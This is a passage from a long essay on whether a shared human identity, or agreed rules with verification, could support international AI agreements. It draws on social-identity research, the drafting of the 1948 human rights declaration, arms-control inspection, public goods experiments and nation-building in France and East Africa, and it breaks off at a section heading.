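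Across 27 studies with 1,842 participants, Wenzel and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.22 between projection and attitudes toward other groups, so projection accounts for roughly 5 percent of the variation in those attitudes. The studies were largely run by proponents of the model, mostly with German participants, and they measured opinions and intentions, not how people treated others. Correlations also can't show that projection causes hostility, though a small experiment with 48 Germans suggests that projection can cause it. Participants who had to argue that Germans were more typically European than the British were then more biased against the British than those who had to argue that both were typical. The cause of projection is less certain. Experiments in *Cognitive Components of Ingroup Projection* suggest that similar judgements can arise from how the mind stores information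 about groups, even when people belong to neither of the groups they are judging.

### Why a wider identity can increase bias

If two groups have nothing in common, their differences may seem merely exotic. Once both belong to a wider group, its standards apply to both. Waldzus and Mummendey found this with Germans judging Poles. When the wider group was Europeans, participants who saw Germans as more typical Europeans viewed Poles less favorably, with a correlation of −0.46. When it was West Europeans, which excluded Poles, the correlation disappeared. The European condition had only 20 participants, so the exact figure means little, but they found the same pattern in a second experiment, with single mothers judging single fathers.

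Humanity includes every possible outgroup, so this projection could happen between any two nations or faiths. A person who thinks that free individuals choose their own religion may regard a society where families choose it as merely different. If the same person comes to see making this choice for oneself as part of being properly human, that society starts to look like a human failure. In *As high as it gets*, Reese, Berthold and Steffens (2016) found some projection at the level of humanity too. Their participants, from a developed country, saw their own group as more typical of all humans when they compared it with people in developing countries.

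When one group claims to be typical of a wider group, it can also provoke other groups to make the same claim. In a study by Finley and Wenzel, psychology students heard that economics students considered themselves the more typical students. Those who identified strongly with psychology responded by making a bigger claim that their own group was typical. Governments may respond similarly. American AI executives write about what they owe humanity, while Chinese officials speak of a "community with a shared future for mankind".

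In this model, the dual identity that Gaertner and Dovidio came to favour can make matters worse, because people who care about both their own group and the wider one have the most reason to want their own to set the standard for the wider one. In one study of 91 Germans, those who identified strongly as both German and European projected the most. Wenzel and colleagues suggest that both models can be right, since a dual identity tends to help when the wider group cuts across the smaller ones, including only some members of each. Chemistry students projected onto natural science students, a group that includes all chemistry and biology students, but not significantly onto students of their own university, which has only some of each. Humanity includes all members of every nation, so it is the riskier kind of wider group.

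The model's proponents prefer instead to give the wider group a prototype that no single group can match. The prototype can be vague, so that people don't agree on what a typical member is like, or complex, so that the group needs different kinds of members, as a football team needs both a goalkeeper and strikers. In the experiment with 213 Germans, half the participants explained what makes Europe diverse and the other half explained what unites it. Those who wrote about diversity saw Germans as less exceptionally European, and their attitudes to the other nation were more favourable, averaging 1.42 rather than 1.08. Both effects were small, and they were statistically significant only because Waldzus and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction.

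Someone drafting a statement about humanity and AI could follow this advice by describing humans as a species with many ways of living, without saying which is most human. But a vague or complex identity might be weak. Wenzel and colleagues acknowledge that people may feel less attached to a group with no clear character, and lose the goodwill that made a common identity worth having. People might not make sacrifices for a group that nobody can describe. Majorities may also resist such a description, because accepting other groups as equally typical means giving up status.

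### Is humanity too large to belong to?

Brewer's 1991 optimal distinctiveness theory gives another reason to expect weak attachment to humanity. She argued that people need both to belong and to be distinct from others. Tiny groups do little to meet the first need and huge ones do nothing to meet the second, so people become most attached to groups between these extremes. Being human doesn't distinguish a person from anyone else. Brewer also thinks that clear boundaries make belonging feel secure, because members then know whom they can rely on, so humanity may satisfy even the need to belong rather poorly.

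In a 1993 experiment, Brewer and her colleagues made some students feel like anonymous members of the student body and then assigned them to groups. These students valued their group more when they believed it was a minority, which fits the theory. But size can't be the whole explanation, because India, with more than 1.4 billion people, and Christianity, with over two billion followers, both inspire great loyalty. Both also have outsiders and contain smaller groups. A Catholic, for example, belongs to a worldwide church and also to a parish where people know her.

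Perhaps people could belong to humanity in the same way, getting their distinctiveness from a nation or a faith while keeping the wider identity. That would satisfy both of Brewer's needs, but it would require a strong attachment to both groups, and the Germans who had that attachment were the most likely to see their own nation as the model for everybody else.

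## The view that agreed rules are enough

People who accept these criticisms can still want a global agreement on AI. In their view, governments need to agree on what to do, such as how large a training run may be before outside inspectors must approve it, but can still disagree about what a human being is and who belongs with whom. The standard example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. Its history supports this view, though less neatly than people often suppose.

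### Agreement on rights but not on reasons

In 1946 the UN set up an eighteen-member commission, chaired by Eleanor Roosevelt, to draft an international bill of rights. UNESCO, the UN's new agency for education, science and culture, wanted a part in the work. Its first head, the biologist Julian Huxley, hoped to create a "single world culture" with its own philosophy, as the anthropologist Mark Goodale recounts in The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018). In March and April 1947 Huxley's staff sent between 150 and 170 copies of a survey on the philosophical basis of human rights to thinkers and institutions around the world. About sixty replied, including Gandhi and the composer Arnold Schoenberg.

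The survey's respondents did not agree on a philosophy. The Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce wrote that critics had already destroyed the theory of natural rights behind earlier declarations. Herbert Read, a British poet and critic, thought it futile to discuss rights until someone had found a cure for sadism and aggression. A committee of experts still wrote a report and sent it to Roosevelt's commission, most of whose members had apparently never heard of the survey. Some members were angry, and the commission voted 8 to 4 against distributing the report to UN members or using it in the drafting. So the diplomats were not writing down common principles that philosophers had already found.

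The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain gave the best-known explanation of how people could agree anyway. He told UNESCO's conference in Mexico City in late 1947 that its members had no common philosophy but could share convictions about how to act. A Christian and a rationalist might accept the same list of rights, each certain, as Maritain himself was, that only his own justification for it was true. He later recalled a meeting where someone was astonished that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on such a list. They said they agreed "provided we are not asked why", a remark that Angelus News' *How a Catholic thinker made human rights universal* quotes from his 1951 book *Man and the State*.

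Maritain claimed less for this kind of agreement than people who repeat his remark tend to assume. The Christian and the rationalist in his example both already believed in democracy. He also thought a lasting peace would require states to give up absolute sovereignty and live under a common law. He admitted this was impossible at the time, and saw practical agreement as the most a divided world could manage for now.

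The American anthropologist Melville Herskovits, responding to the same survey, doubted that the list could be neutral. He argued that "universal" rights contained European and American ideas about the individual and private property, and would end up serving empires. He wrote in a personal capacity, but his statement appeared in the American Anthropological Association's journal and came to be seen as the association's official position, according to its *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights*.

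This objection is serious because people can leave their reasons out of a rule and still build their assumptions into it. The drafters avoided one such assumption by recognising a right to own property "alone as well as in association with others", which covers people who hold land in common. Herskovits's successors were also less hostile to the idea of universal rights. The association's members voted in 1999 to defend human rights along with human differences, and its 2020 statement affirms that everyone has rights, though it still calls earlier attempts to write them down "culture-bound".

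### Chang, Malik and the first article

The commission ignored UNESCO's philosophers but had two of its own, Peng Chun Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon. Roth (2023), in *P.C. Chang and Charles Malik*, argues that they were among the Declaration's most important authors. Chang, a playwright and diplomat who had studied with the American pragmatist John Dewey, wanted a text free of theology and pressed for duties to the community as well as rights. Malik, an Orthodox Christian who had studied with Martin Heidegger, believed that rights came from God and natural law. He wanted to protect individuals and families from the state, and helped secure parents' prior right to choose their children's education.

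Critics have pointed out that both men had a Western education. Roth replies that they drew on several traditions, and that Chang brought concerns from home, such as famine, to the articles on living standards. Both points seem fair, since two cosmopolitan professors could make the text less European without being typical of the people they represented.

In the autumn of 1948 a General Assembly committee chaired by Malik took up the commission's draft. The committee held 81 meetings on it, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. One dispute was over Article 1, in which the drafters had written that human beings are "endowed by nature with reason and conscience". Brazil's delegation wanted to add that God had created them in his image. Belgium's delegate proposed cutting "by nature" because he feared the phrase would lead to long philosophical arguments.

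Chang supported the cut. According to the United Nations (1948) record of the meeting on 7 October, he reminded the other delegates that China's people made up a large part of humanity and had ideals of their own, such as good manners and consideration for others. He would not ask for the Declaration to include these, and he hoped that his colleagues would show the same restraint about metaphysics. This applied Maritain's idea to the meeting, with each side holding back the part of its beliefs that the others couldn't accept.

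The committee deleted "by nature" by 29 votes to 4, with 9 abstentions, according to Columbia University's *Article 1*. Chang then proposed dropping the mention of reason and conscience too, but Malik insisted that the article should state what distinguishes humans from animals. The Soviet delegate, Alexei Pavlov, pointed out that they could keep the words without naming the source of these qualities. The final text therefore reads "They are endowed with reason and conscience", which allows Christians to attribute them to God and atheists to evolution.

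Even with the source left out, the sentence still names reason as a mark of being human, which is close to the definition that Wynter thinks Europeans used to exclude the people they conquered. The United Nations' *Draft International Declaration of Human Rights* (1948) records that Chang also proposed, unsuccessfully, to delete the word "born" because he thought it recalled Rousseau's theory that people are naturally good. Women on a separate UN commission got "men" changed to "human beings", although "brotherhood" stayed.

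### The vote and the people who had none

On 10 December 1948, 48 countries voted for the Declaration and none voted against it. The country list in the United Nations' *International Bill of Human Rights* (1948) shows that eight countries abstained: the Soviet Union, five other communist states, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Honduras and Yemen didn't vote. South Africa objected to the provisions on racial discrimination, and the Soviet government complained that the Declaration neglected the sovereignty of states.

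Saudi Arabia objected mainly to the freedom to change one's religion. Pakistan's foreign minister, Muhammad Zafrullah Khan, defended this freedom on Islamic grounds in the debate before the vote. In the United Nations (1948) record, he quotes the Koran to show that nobody may compel belief, and adds that Islam, as a missionary religion, grants other faiths the same right to seek converts that it claims for itself. A secular liberal would support the same article for quite different reasons, so people can agree on a rule without sharing a tradition. Sharing one doesn't guarantee agreement either, since Pakistan and Saudi Arabia had the same scripture and took different positions.

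Most people alive in 1948 had little say in the Declaration. The vote of 48 to none counted only governments, and only those that already had a seat at the UN. When the UN began in 1945, 750 million people, nearly a third of humanity, lived in territories that depended on colonial powers, according to the United Nations. Britain, France and Belgium voted for universal rights while ruling many of these people. Germany and Japan weren't members, and Chang's government lost mainland China to the communists within a year of the vote. The absence of so many people doesn't show that they would have rejected the Declaration, and independence movements later used its language against the empires that had voted for it.

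### How agreement differs from a truce

The American philosopher John Rawls asked how a free society could last when its citizens hold conflicting religions and philosophies. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he proposed an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles of justice for moral reasons that each draws from their own beliefs. Zafrullah Khan's defence of religious freedom is a good example of this reasoning, and Roth likens Chang's approach to Rawls's.

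Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, or truce, which both sides keep because neither can win. In sixteenth-century Europe, Catholics and Protestants both thought that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Where they tolerated each other, it was because they had to, and either side would have stopped if it had become strong enough. People in an overlapping consensus believe in the principles they share, so they keep to them even when they gain the power to break them.

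The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a more modest kind of agreement in a 1995 article on how judges decide cases. He noticed that people often agree on a particular result, and perhaps on a simple rule behind it, without settling any deeper theory. He called these incompletely theorized agreements. People may all want to protect an endangered species, though one thinks humans have duties to nature, another hopes the species will yield a medicine and a third worries about the wider ecosystem. Rawls looked for consensus on fairly abstract principles of justice, whereas Sunstein thought that people who disagree about abstractions can often agree on the details.

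Sunstein's agreements need not be truces either. Everyone in his example wants the species to survive, and no one is waiting for the others to weaken before hunting it. But because people leave their reasons unstated, it can be hard to tell whether an agreement is a truce. If the American and Chinese governments both signed a limit on training runs, their signatures wouldn't show whether each believed that larger runs were too dangerous or one was waiting until it had enough chips to win.

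Rawls thought consensus across the world would have to cover less than consensus within a liberal democracy. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he described Article 1 of the Declaration as a statement of liberal aspirations. His own list of human rights that every society must respect was shorter, and included life, freedom from slavery and some liberty of conscience. A government that wants agreement on AI from countries that aren't democracies may need to be similarly selective about what it asks them to accept.

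### Kant's federation

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), the philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed a federation of free states that would give up war with one another but keep their own governments and laws rather than merge into a world state. Unlike an ordinary peace treaty, which ends one war, the federation was meant to end war altogether and to grow as more states joined.

Kant conceded that a world republic was the rational solution in theory, but he thought states would never accept one. He also argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a power that absorbed all the others would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He thought differences of language and religion helped prevent this by keeping peoples apart, so he saw some protection in the divisions that advocates of a common identity hope to overcome.

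Kant probably gave the boldest statement of the view that rules are enough. He wrote that even a nation of devils could set up a state, provided they were intelligent, because the right laws would make their selfish aims check each other. However, he also expected every member of his proposed federation of states to be a republic, in which the citizens who would bear the burdens of a war have to consent to it. China and the United States wouldn't both meet that condition. Hegel later objected that the federation, which had no power to enforce its rules, would last only as long as each state chose to stay in it.

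### How inspectors replaced trust

Cold War arms control is a better test for AI than the Declaration, because the two governments were rivals and the rules were binding. On 8 December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Neither government thought that the other shared its values. Reagan liked to quote the Russian proverb "trust, but verify", and the treaty's verification procedures meant that the two sides needed little trust in each other.

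Each government first gave the other a list of its missiles and launchers and where it kept them. Inspectors then visited the listed sites to check the numbers, and later watched the missiles being burned, blown up or crushed. After that, each side could make a limited number of short-notice inspections each year. Inspectors named the site only once they had arrived in the country, and their hosts had nine hours to get them there. Both governments also watched by satellite and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

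Banning the whole class of missiles made cheating easier to detect, because any missile found after the deadline was a violation. If each side had been allowed to keep 200, an inspector who found one would have had to work out whether that side was over its limit.

A Soviet factory at Votkinsk made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. The Soviet government therefore let American inspectors live near the factory and check what left it around the clock for up to thirteen years. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

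Verification also depended on political change. Soviet leaders had resisted intrusive inspections for decades and accepted them only after Gorbachev changed his country's policy. Still, he and Reagan could reach agreement without their peoples feeling like one group, as long as each side was confident that it would notice cheating in time to respond.

AI would be harder to inspect than missiles, which are large and come from factories whose gates inspectors can watch. A data centre training a forbidden model may look from outside like one running permitted software, and a finished model can be copied quickly. Inspectors might instead count the specialised chips, since these are physical and few companies can make the best ones, but they would still need to find out what the chips were doing. The incident channel that the American and Chinese governments announced in September 2026 requires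 no such inspections.

### When rules demand sacrifice or interpretation

Critics suspect that thin agreements work only when they require little of the parties. The Declaration required little of the states that voted for it. It wasn't legally binding, and the United States could vote for it while its southern states enforced racial segregation. New Zealand's delegate warned before the vote that the UN would not have met its obligations until it had also adopted a binding covenant and ways of enforcing it. The UN didn't adopt two such covenants until 1966, and it took another ten years for enough states to ratify them to bring them into force.

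The missile treaty required greater sacrifices, and the Soviet Union gave up over twice as many missiles as the United States. But each government kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, and the treaty removed American missiles in West Germany that could have reached Soviet territory within minutes. Both governments could reasonably think that they were safer with the treaty than without it. Two governments might think the same of an AI slowdown if both feared losing control of their AI systems. A slowdown would be much harder to justify to a government that thought the danger was exaggerated.

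Miller's claim that people accept losses only within a community of mutual trust has most force here. Supporters of agreed rules can answer that governments can compensate those who lose out instead of appealing to solidarity. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, richer countries agreed to help cover poorer countries' costs, and every UN member eventually joined. But the chemicals had affordable substitutes, and it isn't obvious what payment would make up for losing a lead in AI.

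People who agree on a rule but not on its purpose may also have no shared way to interpret it in a case they didn't foresee. Two governments might ban "uncontrolled" AI systems, one because it fears human extinction and the other because it fears unrest at home. A system that never disobeys its operators but helps citizens evade censorship would be acceptable to the first government and intolerable to the second. Sunstein accepts that leaving theory aside works less well when circumstances change, and the judges he describes at least have higher courts to settle their disputes, which rival governments often lack.

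The missile treaty eventually ran into this problem. Its inspections ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the American government publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia later insisted that the missile's range was below 500 kilometres, and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned weapons. The dispute over the missile was mostly about facts, while the dispute over Romania was partly about what counted as a launcher. A joint commission set up to handle such disputes did not resolve either one.

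The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. American officials also pointed to China, which had never joined and had built a large force of the missiles the treaty banned. The agreement had lasted 31 years, but it ended much as Rawls would expect a truce to end, when the balance of power had changed. A slowdown in AI development agreed by two countries would similarly be vulnerable to a third that caught up.

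### Can rules create trust?

Defenders of the view reply that rules can also produce trust, which critics treat as something people must have before they make rules. The political scientists Bo Rothstein and Dietlind Stolle argue that people learn to trust strangers when courts and officials treat everyone impartially. This is plausible, and countries with honest officials tend to have more trusting citizens, but trusting citizens may also find it easier to build honest institutions.

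Agreements can also gain force that their signatories never intended. The Soviet Union abstained from the 1948 vote on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but in 1975 it signed the Helsinki Final Act, which committed it to act in line with the Declaration. Its leaders mainly wanted recognition of Europe's post-war borders. Dissidents in Moscow then set up a group to report violations, and others in Czechoslovakia cited the same commitments in their manifesto, Charter 77. The agreement gave governments and citizens a common text to argue about, though it hardly created trust between them, and the authorities jailed many of the dissidents.

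Rawls thought a truce could deepen in a similar way. People first accept toleration because they are tired of fighting, then get used to its benefits, and eventually come to value it for its own sake. The history of religious toleration in Europe fits this account fairly well, though the change was slow. The Peace of Westphalia ended the worst of the continent's religious wars in 1648, but the Catholic Church did not declare religious freedom a human right until 1965.

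## Whether identifying with humanity makes people cooperate

Europeans took centuries to turn religious toleration into more than a truce, but an agreement on AI would have to hold from the start. To study whether a shared human identity would help, psychologists and economists have given people small sums of money and observed whom they choose to benefit.

### A game with neighbours and foreigners

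In a public goods game, each player chooses how much money to keep and how much to pay into a fund that benefits a group. Nancy Buchan, Gianluca Grimalda, Marilynn Brewer and their colleagues used a version with a local group inside a worldwide one, so players also had to choose between their neighbours and the world. They recruited about 200 adults in each of six countries: the United States, Italy, Russia, Argentina, South Africa and Iran. Most participants lived in or near a large city, such as Columbus in Ohio or Kazan in Russia, so they don't represent their countries as a whole.

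Each player received ten tokens, worth 50 American cents each after an adjustment for local prices, and divided them among three accounts. Tokens in the personal account stayed with the player. The researchers doubled any tokens in the local account and split them equally among the player and three other people from the same area. They tripled any tokens in the world account and split them equally among twelve people: the same four, plus four from each of two other countries. The players didn't know which countries these were. A player therefore got back the whole of a token put in the personal account, half of one put in the local account and a quarter of one put in the world account.

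| Account | Player gets back | Each other member gets | Total for all members | Each member's final tokens if everyone pays in all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 1 | nothing | 1 | 10 |
| Local | 0.5 | 0.5 (3 people) | 2 | 20 |
| World | 0.25 | 0.25 (11 people) | 3 | 30 |

Suppose a player in Milan pays all ten tokens into the world account and nobody else contributes. Each of the twelve players gets 2.5 tokens, so she ends up $3.75 worse off than if she had kept her money. If she had chosen the local account, she and her three neighbours would have received five tokens each. Choosing the world account instead costs her and each neighbour 2.5 tokens and gives 2.5 tokens to each of the eight foreigners. A selfish player keeps everything, whatever the others do, although everyone would triple their money if they all paid all of it into the world account.

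The players also made two other decisions, one with only a personal and a local account and one with a national account in place of the world account. They did not learn the results until the end.

### What the players did

In 2009 the team reported that people in more globalised countries paid more into the world account, as did individuals with more connections abroad. The sceptical reply in Cognition and Culture's *The future of human cooperation* called this "minuscule evidence" on a major issue. The team's 2011 paper, *Global Social Identity and Global Cooperation*, scored players on how attached they said they felt to "the world as a whole", how strongly they defined themselves as members of it and how close they felt to its other members. Players with higher scores paid more into the world account, even after accounting for how much they expected others to pay.

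Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer (2018) found in *Social identity mediates the positive effect of globalization on individual cooperation* that average attachment to the world was weaker than attachment to the community or the nation in all six countries, although the gap was small in the United States. But the attachments tended to go together. Players who scored one standard deviation higher on national identity scored about 0.42 standard deviations higher on global identity, which fits Allport's picture of circles that people can care about at once.

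In *Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels*, Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer (2023) reanalysed the same data to test whether people who identify more with the world contribute less to groups closer to home. They compared people with the highest and lowest possible scores for global identity, holding constant their other attachments and characteristics such as age and income. The highest scorers put 1.77 more tokens into the world account, 1.28 more into the national account, and 1.34 more into the local account when it was the only shared one. The size of the world account difference is uncertain, but its plausible range, about 1 to 2.5 tokens, is clearly above zero. The estimated difference was worth about 89 cents, and most pairs of people differ in global identity by much less than these two extremes.

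National identity was less strongly linked to cooperation than Miller's argument about solidarity would suggest. It had no clear link with contributions to the national account, and people at the top of the national identity scale contributed 1.34 fewer tokens to the local account than people at the bottom. But the researchers held global identity constant, so these figures compare people who are equally attached to the world but differ in national attachment, and we can infer little from them about patriots in general.

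The link between global identity and the world account also varied between countries. It was strongest in Iran and absent in Russia. Each country's sample was small, and the researchers hadn't checked that people in different countries understood the questions the same way.

Players as a whole paid about as much into the world account as into the national one, which suggests little favouritism towards compatriots. Romano and colleagues found more favouritism in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (2021), with a similar degree of national parochialism, meaning a preference for cooperating with compatriots, in every country they studied. The results may differ because the world account in the nested game also paid the player's neighbours, and because the game did not link the foreigners who benefited to any particular country that a player might dislike.

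Individuals still differ within each country. *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism* (2023) covers 11,063 people in the United States, China and four other Asian societies, and links a more global outlook to less favouritism. Only about a quarter of participants returned for the second round a few months later, so the study is better evidence about how people differ than about whether those differences last.

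### Does identity come before generosity?

The players in the six countries answered the identity questions after dividing their tokens. Someone who has just given several dollars to foreigners has a reason to describe herself as attached to the world, if only to make sense of her choice. Part of the link between identity and cooperation could therefore exist because cooperating made players identify more with the world.

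Generosity might also explain the link, if generous people both pay more and feel closer to everyone. The 2023 result gives this some support, because players with a strong global identity paid more into every account, including one that helped only their neighbours. However, the 1.77 tokens are what remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each player had paid neighbours in the simplest decision, so generosity probably isn't the whole explanation. In 2018 Grimalda and colleagues found that global identity could account for about 32 percent of the link between having connections abroad and paying into the world account, but said this didn't prove that one caused the other.

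Players with a strong global identity expected others to pay more, and this expectation accounted for about 40 percent of the link between their identity and their own payments to the world account. They were also too hopeful. When Grimalda and colleagues compared players' guesses with actual payments at the world level, those with the strongest global identity were off by 0.8 tokens more than those with the weakest. The game gave no feedback, so players did not find out that they had been too trusting, but a government that limited its AI companies and then watched a rival race ahead would find out quickly.

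### Masks, strangers and COVID-19

The pandemic let researchers study a global problem with higher stakes. Barragan, Oliveira and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying with all humanity predicts cooperative health behaviors and helpful responding*, surveyed 2,537 people in 87 countries and territories between April and June 2020. They used four questions from McFarland's scale of identification with all humanity, asked how likely people were to wash their hands, keep their distance and follow other official advice, and gave them four imaginary dilemmas. In one, a family of three had ten masks and a local hospital urgently needed some. In another, the respondent met a person with symptoms beside a lonely road and had to decide whether to leave them.

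After the researchers controlled for nine other factors, including identification with community and nation, only identification with humanity predicted more cooperative answers to all five questions. But by the researchers' formula, the effects ranged from about 0.05 to 0.19 standard deviations, all below the 0.2 that psychologists conventionally call a small effect. A respondent who scored one standard deviation higher on the scale offered roughly half a mask more, and the average offer was five.

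These were self-reports, and the study didn't test whether respondents would actually give someone a mask. They gave themselves an average of 17.8 out of 20 for following health advice, which seems high. Earlier research had found that people who identify with all humanity also care somewhat more about making a good impression. Barragan and colleagues reply that a wish to look good should have made national identity predict the answers just as well. That is reasonable, but caring about everyone may look better than caring about one's country. A simpler problem is that two of the four questions about identifying with humanity asked how much respondents wanted to help people all over the world, so it isn't very surprising that those who said "very much" also said they would help a stranger.

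The sample was not representative either. Nearly three quarters of respondents had a university degree, and they had chosen to take an online survey about COVID-19.

### Trying to create the bond

To show that identifying with humanity makes people cooperate, researchers have to change how strongly people identify with it and then see whether they act differently. The results so far are mixed. Grimalda and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment of theirs, drawing people's attention to the global side of the pandemic didn't increase their donations to local, national or global causes. Sparkman and colleagues' American experiments strengthened people's bond with humanity but not their concern for it.

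Perhaps these attempts were too mild. Some psychologists study a much stronger bond called identity fusion, in which a person's identity seems to merge with the group's. Fused people keep a strong sense of being individuals and treat other members more like family, whereas people who merely identify with a group tend to see its members, including themselves, as interchangeable. In 2009, William Swann and his colleagues introduced a measure of fusion in which people choose how far a circle representing them overlaps with a circle representing the group. Fused people are more likely to say they would fight or die for the group.

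The Oxford anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse argues that fusion comes from believing a group shares one's ancestry, or from going through intense experiences together. He and his colleagues found fusion among Libyan revolutionaries in 2011, many of whom felt as bound to their battalion as to their families. In *Why Care for Humanity?* (2024), Lukas Reinhardt and Whitehouse looked for the same two causes of fusion with humanity as a whole.

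To study the role of shared ancestry, the researchers showed Americans a talk by the journalist A. J. Jacobs, who argues that all living people are cousins in one family. Viewers reported a stronger bond with humanity than a comparison group who hadn't watched it. To study shared experience, the researchers looked at mothers in many countries and found that sharing the experience of motherhood was associated with a stronger bond to mothers elsewhere.

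The talk is better evidence of cause, because the researchers decided who would watch it. It also gives people a reason for the bond that is true of everyone. But a feeling that people report soon after an uplifting talk could easily fade within days, while an agreement to limit AI might have to last for years. Motherhood connects women across borders, but most men and many women haven't experienced it. It is hard to think of an intense experience that all eight billion people share. The Libyans' bond formed during a war and helped them fight other Libyans.

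### Changing the payoffs instead

Pilgrim, Stewart and Raihani (2025), in *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game*, used a version of the circle measure in an online experiment, but they varied the rewards for cooperating rather than trying to change how participants felt. Players were in 171 groups of six, each split into two halves, and played twenty rounds. In each round, a player had one coin, worth five pence, and could keep it or invest it. If at least four players invested in the whole group, all six received two coins each. In most groups, players could also invest in their own half, and if at least two did, all three members of that half received two coins each.

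Players invested in the whole group 68 percent of the time when it was the only group they could invest in, but 45 percent of the time when they could also invest in their own half. In a third set of groups, the researchers kept both options but raised the reward for the whole group's success from 2 coins to 2.5, and players invested in the whole group 61 percent of the time. The increase, worth two and a half pence, therefore restored most of the lost cooperation. Players kept about as many coins for themselves in all three conditions, so the larger reward shifted investment from their own half to the whole group rather than making them more generous.

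Players who felt closer to the whole group than to their own half before the game were also more likely to invest in the whole group in the first round. A ten-point difference in closeness on a hundred-point scale was associated with odds roughly a third higher. Measuring identity first avoids the problem with the six-country questionnaire, but it still doesn't show that identity caused the investment. Success also seemed to influence identity, as people felt closer to a group after it had succeeded. Over the twenty rounds, both cooperation in the whole group and closeness to it declined.

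This partly supports both sides of the argument. Rules that reward cooperation can work without anyone's feelings changing first, and successful cooperation may then create some of the attachment that advocates of a common identity want. If the cooperation fails, that attachment may disappear too.

The attachment may have been shallow. Participants rated their closeness to the whole group at about 90 out of 100 before they had played at all, although the group was an invented place called Allshire containing five strangers. More worryingly, players rated their closeness to the other half of the group at 63 when they could invest only in the whole, and at about 50 or less when each half had its own fund. Pilgrim and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, but they suggest that players had begun to see the other half as competitors. National AI programmes could affect attempts at joint control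 similarly, by giving each country something of its own to invest in.

### From tokens to an AI agreement

The player in Milan could lose at most $10 across her three decisions, in a session that paid people an average of $34. A government that accepted a binding limit on AI could lose military advantage, tax revenue and new medicines, and its people might bear those losses for years. Behaviour in games like these also only weakly predicts behaviour elsewhere. A review that Grimalda and colleagues cite found an average correlation of 0.14 between the two, so one accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in the other.

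Governments also differ from players in a game, because an official who negotiates a limit on AI risks other people's money and safety and has to answer to them. Whether ordinary citizens identify with humanity could still matter, because voters who care about foreigners may forgive a leader for accepting a limit that sets their own country back. None of these experiments tests whether voters would do so.

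Cooperation might in some respects be easier in an AI agreement than in the games. Players in the six countries decided anonymously, and nobody could punish them for keeping everything. A treaty can include inspections and penalties, which change the payoffs as the larger reward did in the study by Pilgrim and colleagues. The researchers list their small groups as a limitation, because one person rarely makes much difference to a global problem. But small groups may be a better model of AI than of climate change. Only a few countries can build frontier AI, so each one's decision to join or stay out could determine whether a limit works.

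But every player knew that the world account tripled their money, whereas governments and companies disagree about whether slowing down AI would benefit humanity. A person who identifies strongly with humanity and thinks AI will soon cure cancer has a good reason to oppose a slowdown.

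## How states have built common identities across divided populations

Researchers who tried to strengthen people's bond with humanity worked with each participant for an hour or less. Governments have had years, and much more power over the people whose loyalties they wanted to change. Some have built a stronger common identity in populations divided by dozens of languages or recent massacres, often by force. The evidence that their policies caused the change is stronger in some countries than in others.

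### Schools, roads and conscription in France

An official survey in 1863 found that people did not speak French in more than 8,000 of France's communes, which held about a quarter of its population. Eugen Weber's *Peasants into Frenchmen* (1976) argues that France became a unified nation mostly between 1870 and 1914, much later than people usually suppose. New local roads and railways drew peasants into a national market, where French was useful. Conscription sent young men away to serve beside recruits from other regions. The government made primary schooling free in 1881 and compulsory in 1882, and teachers taught in French.

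François Guizot, a politician who had expanded elementary schooling in the 1830s, saw the "governance of minds" as the great problem of modern societies, according to Weber (quoted in Econlib 2013). In parts of Brittany and southern France, teachers made a child who spoke the local language at school carry a token, such as a wooden clog, until he caught a classmate doing the same. They punished whoever held it at the end of the day.

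Historians still argue about how fast this worked. A reviewer in The Spectator (1977) found it hard to believe that schools, railways and the army had transformed the countryside by 1914. Baycroft (1995), in an article also called *Peasants into Frenchmen*, accepts most of Weber's model but finds a different order of events among Flemish peasants in the north. French spread among them in two surges, before 1860 and after 1945. They became loyal to France between those dates, decades before they gave up their own language and customs, which suggests that people can join a nation without first sharing its language. Baycroft attributes this loyalty to the steady presence of the central administration.

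Weber's history can't show which of the government's tools mattered, because the government introduced them all within a few decades, as newspapers spread and incomes rose. To find out what nation-building policies do, researchers need to compare similar people whom governments treated differently.

### Two districts in Kenya and Tanzania

*Tribe or Nation?* (Miguel, 2004) compares Busia, in western Kenya, with Meatu, in western Tanzania. The two districts lie on either side of a border that colonial powers drew, and had broadly similar geography, colonial history and ethnic diversity. After independence, Tanzania's first president, Julius Nyerere, promoted Swahili as a national language, rewrote the school curriculum around the nation and replaced traditional chiefs with elected village governments. Kenya's leaders did far less of this, and may have made ethnic divisions worse.

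Miguel studied what communities paid for together. Parents in western Kenya raised money locally for classrooms, desks and textbooks, so each family had to decide how much to give to a school that other groups' children would also use. This resembles a public goods game, but with stakes that mattered to the players. Kenyan communities of average diversity had 25 percent less primary school funding per pupil and 30 percent fewer desks than communities with a single ethnic group. In the Tanzanian district, diversity made almost no difference to either, and the small differences could easily have been due to chance. Miguel found a similar pattern for the upkeep of wells.

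He acknowledges that two districts are a small sample and that he had no data on how they had changed over time. Meatu is also much drier than Busia, and the two could differ in other ways that affect how people cooperate. Even if policy explains the whole gap, part of it may come from Kenyan politicians setting groups against each other rather than from Nyerere's policies.

### What Tanzania's schools changed

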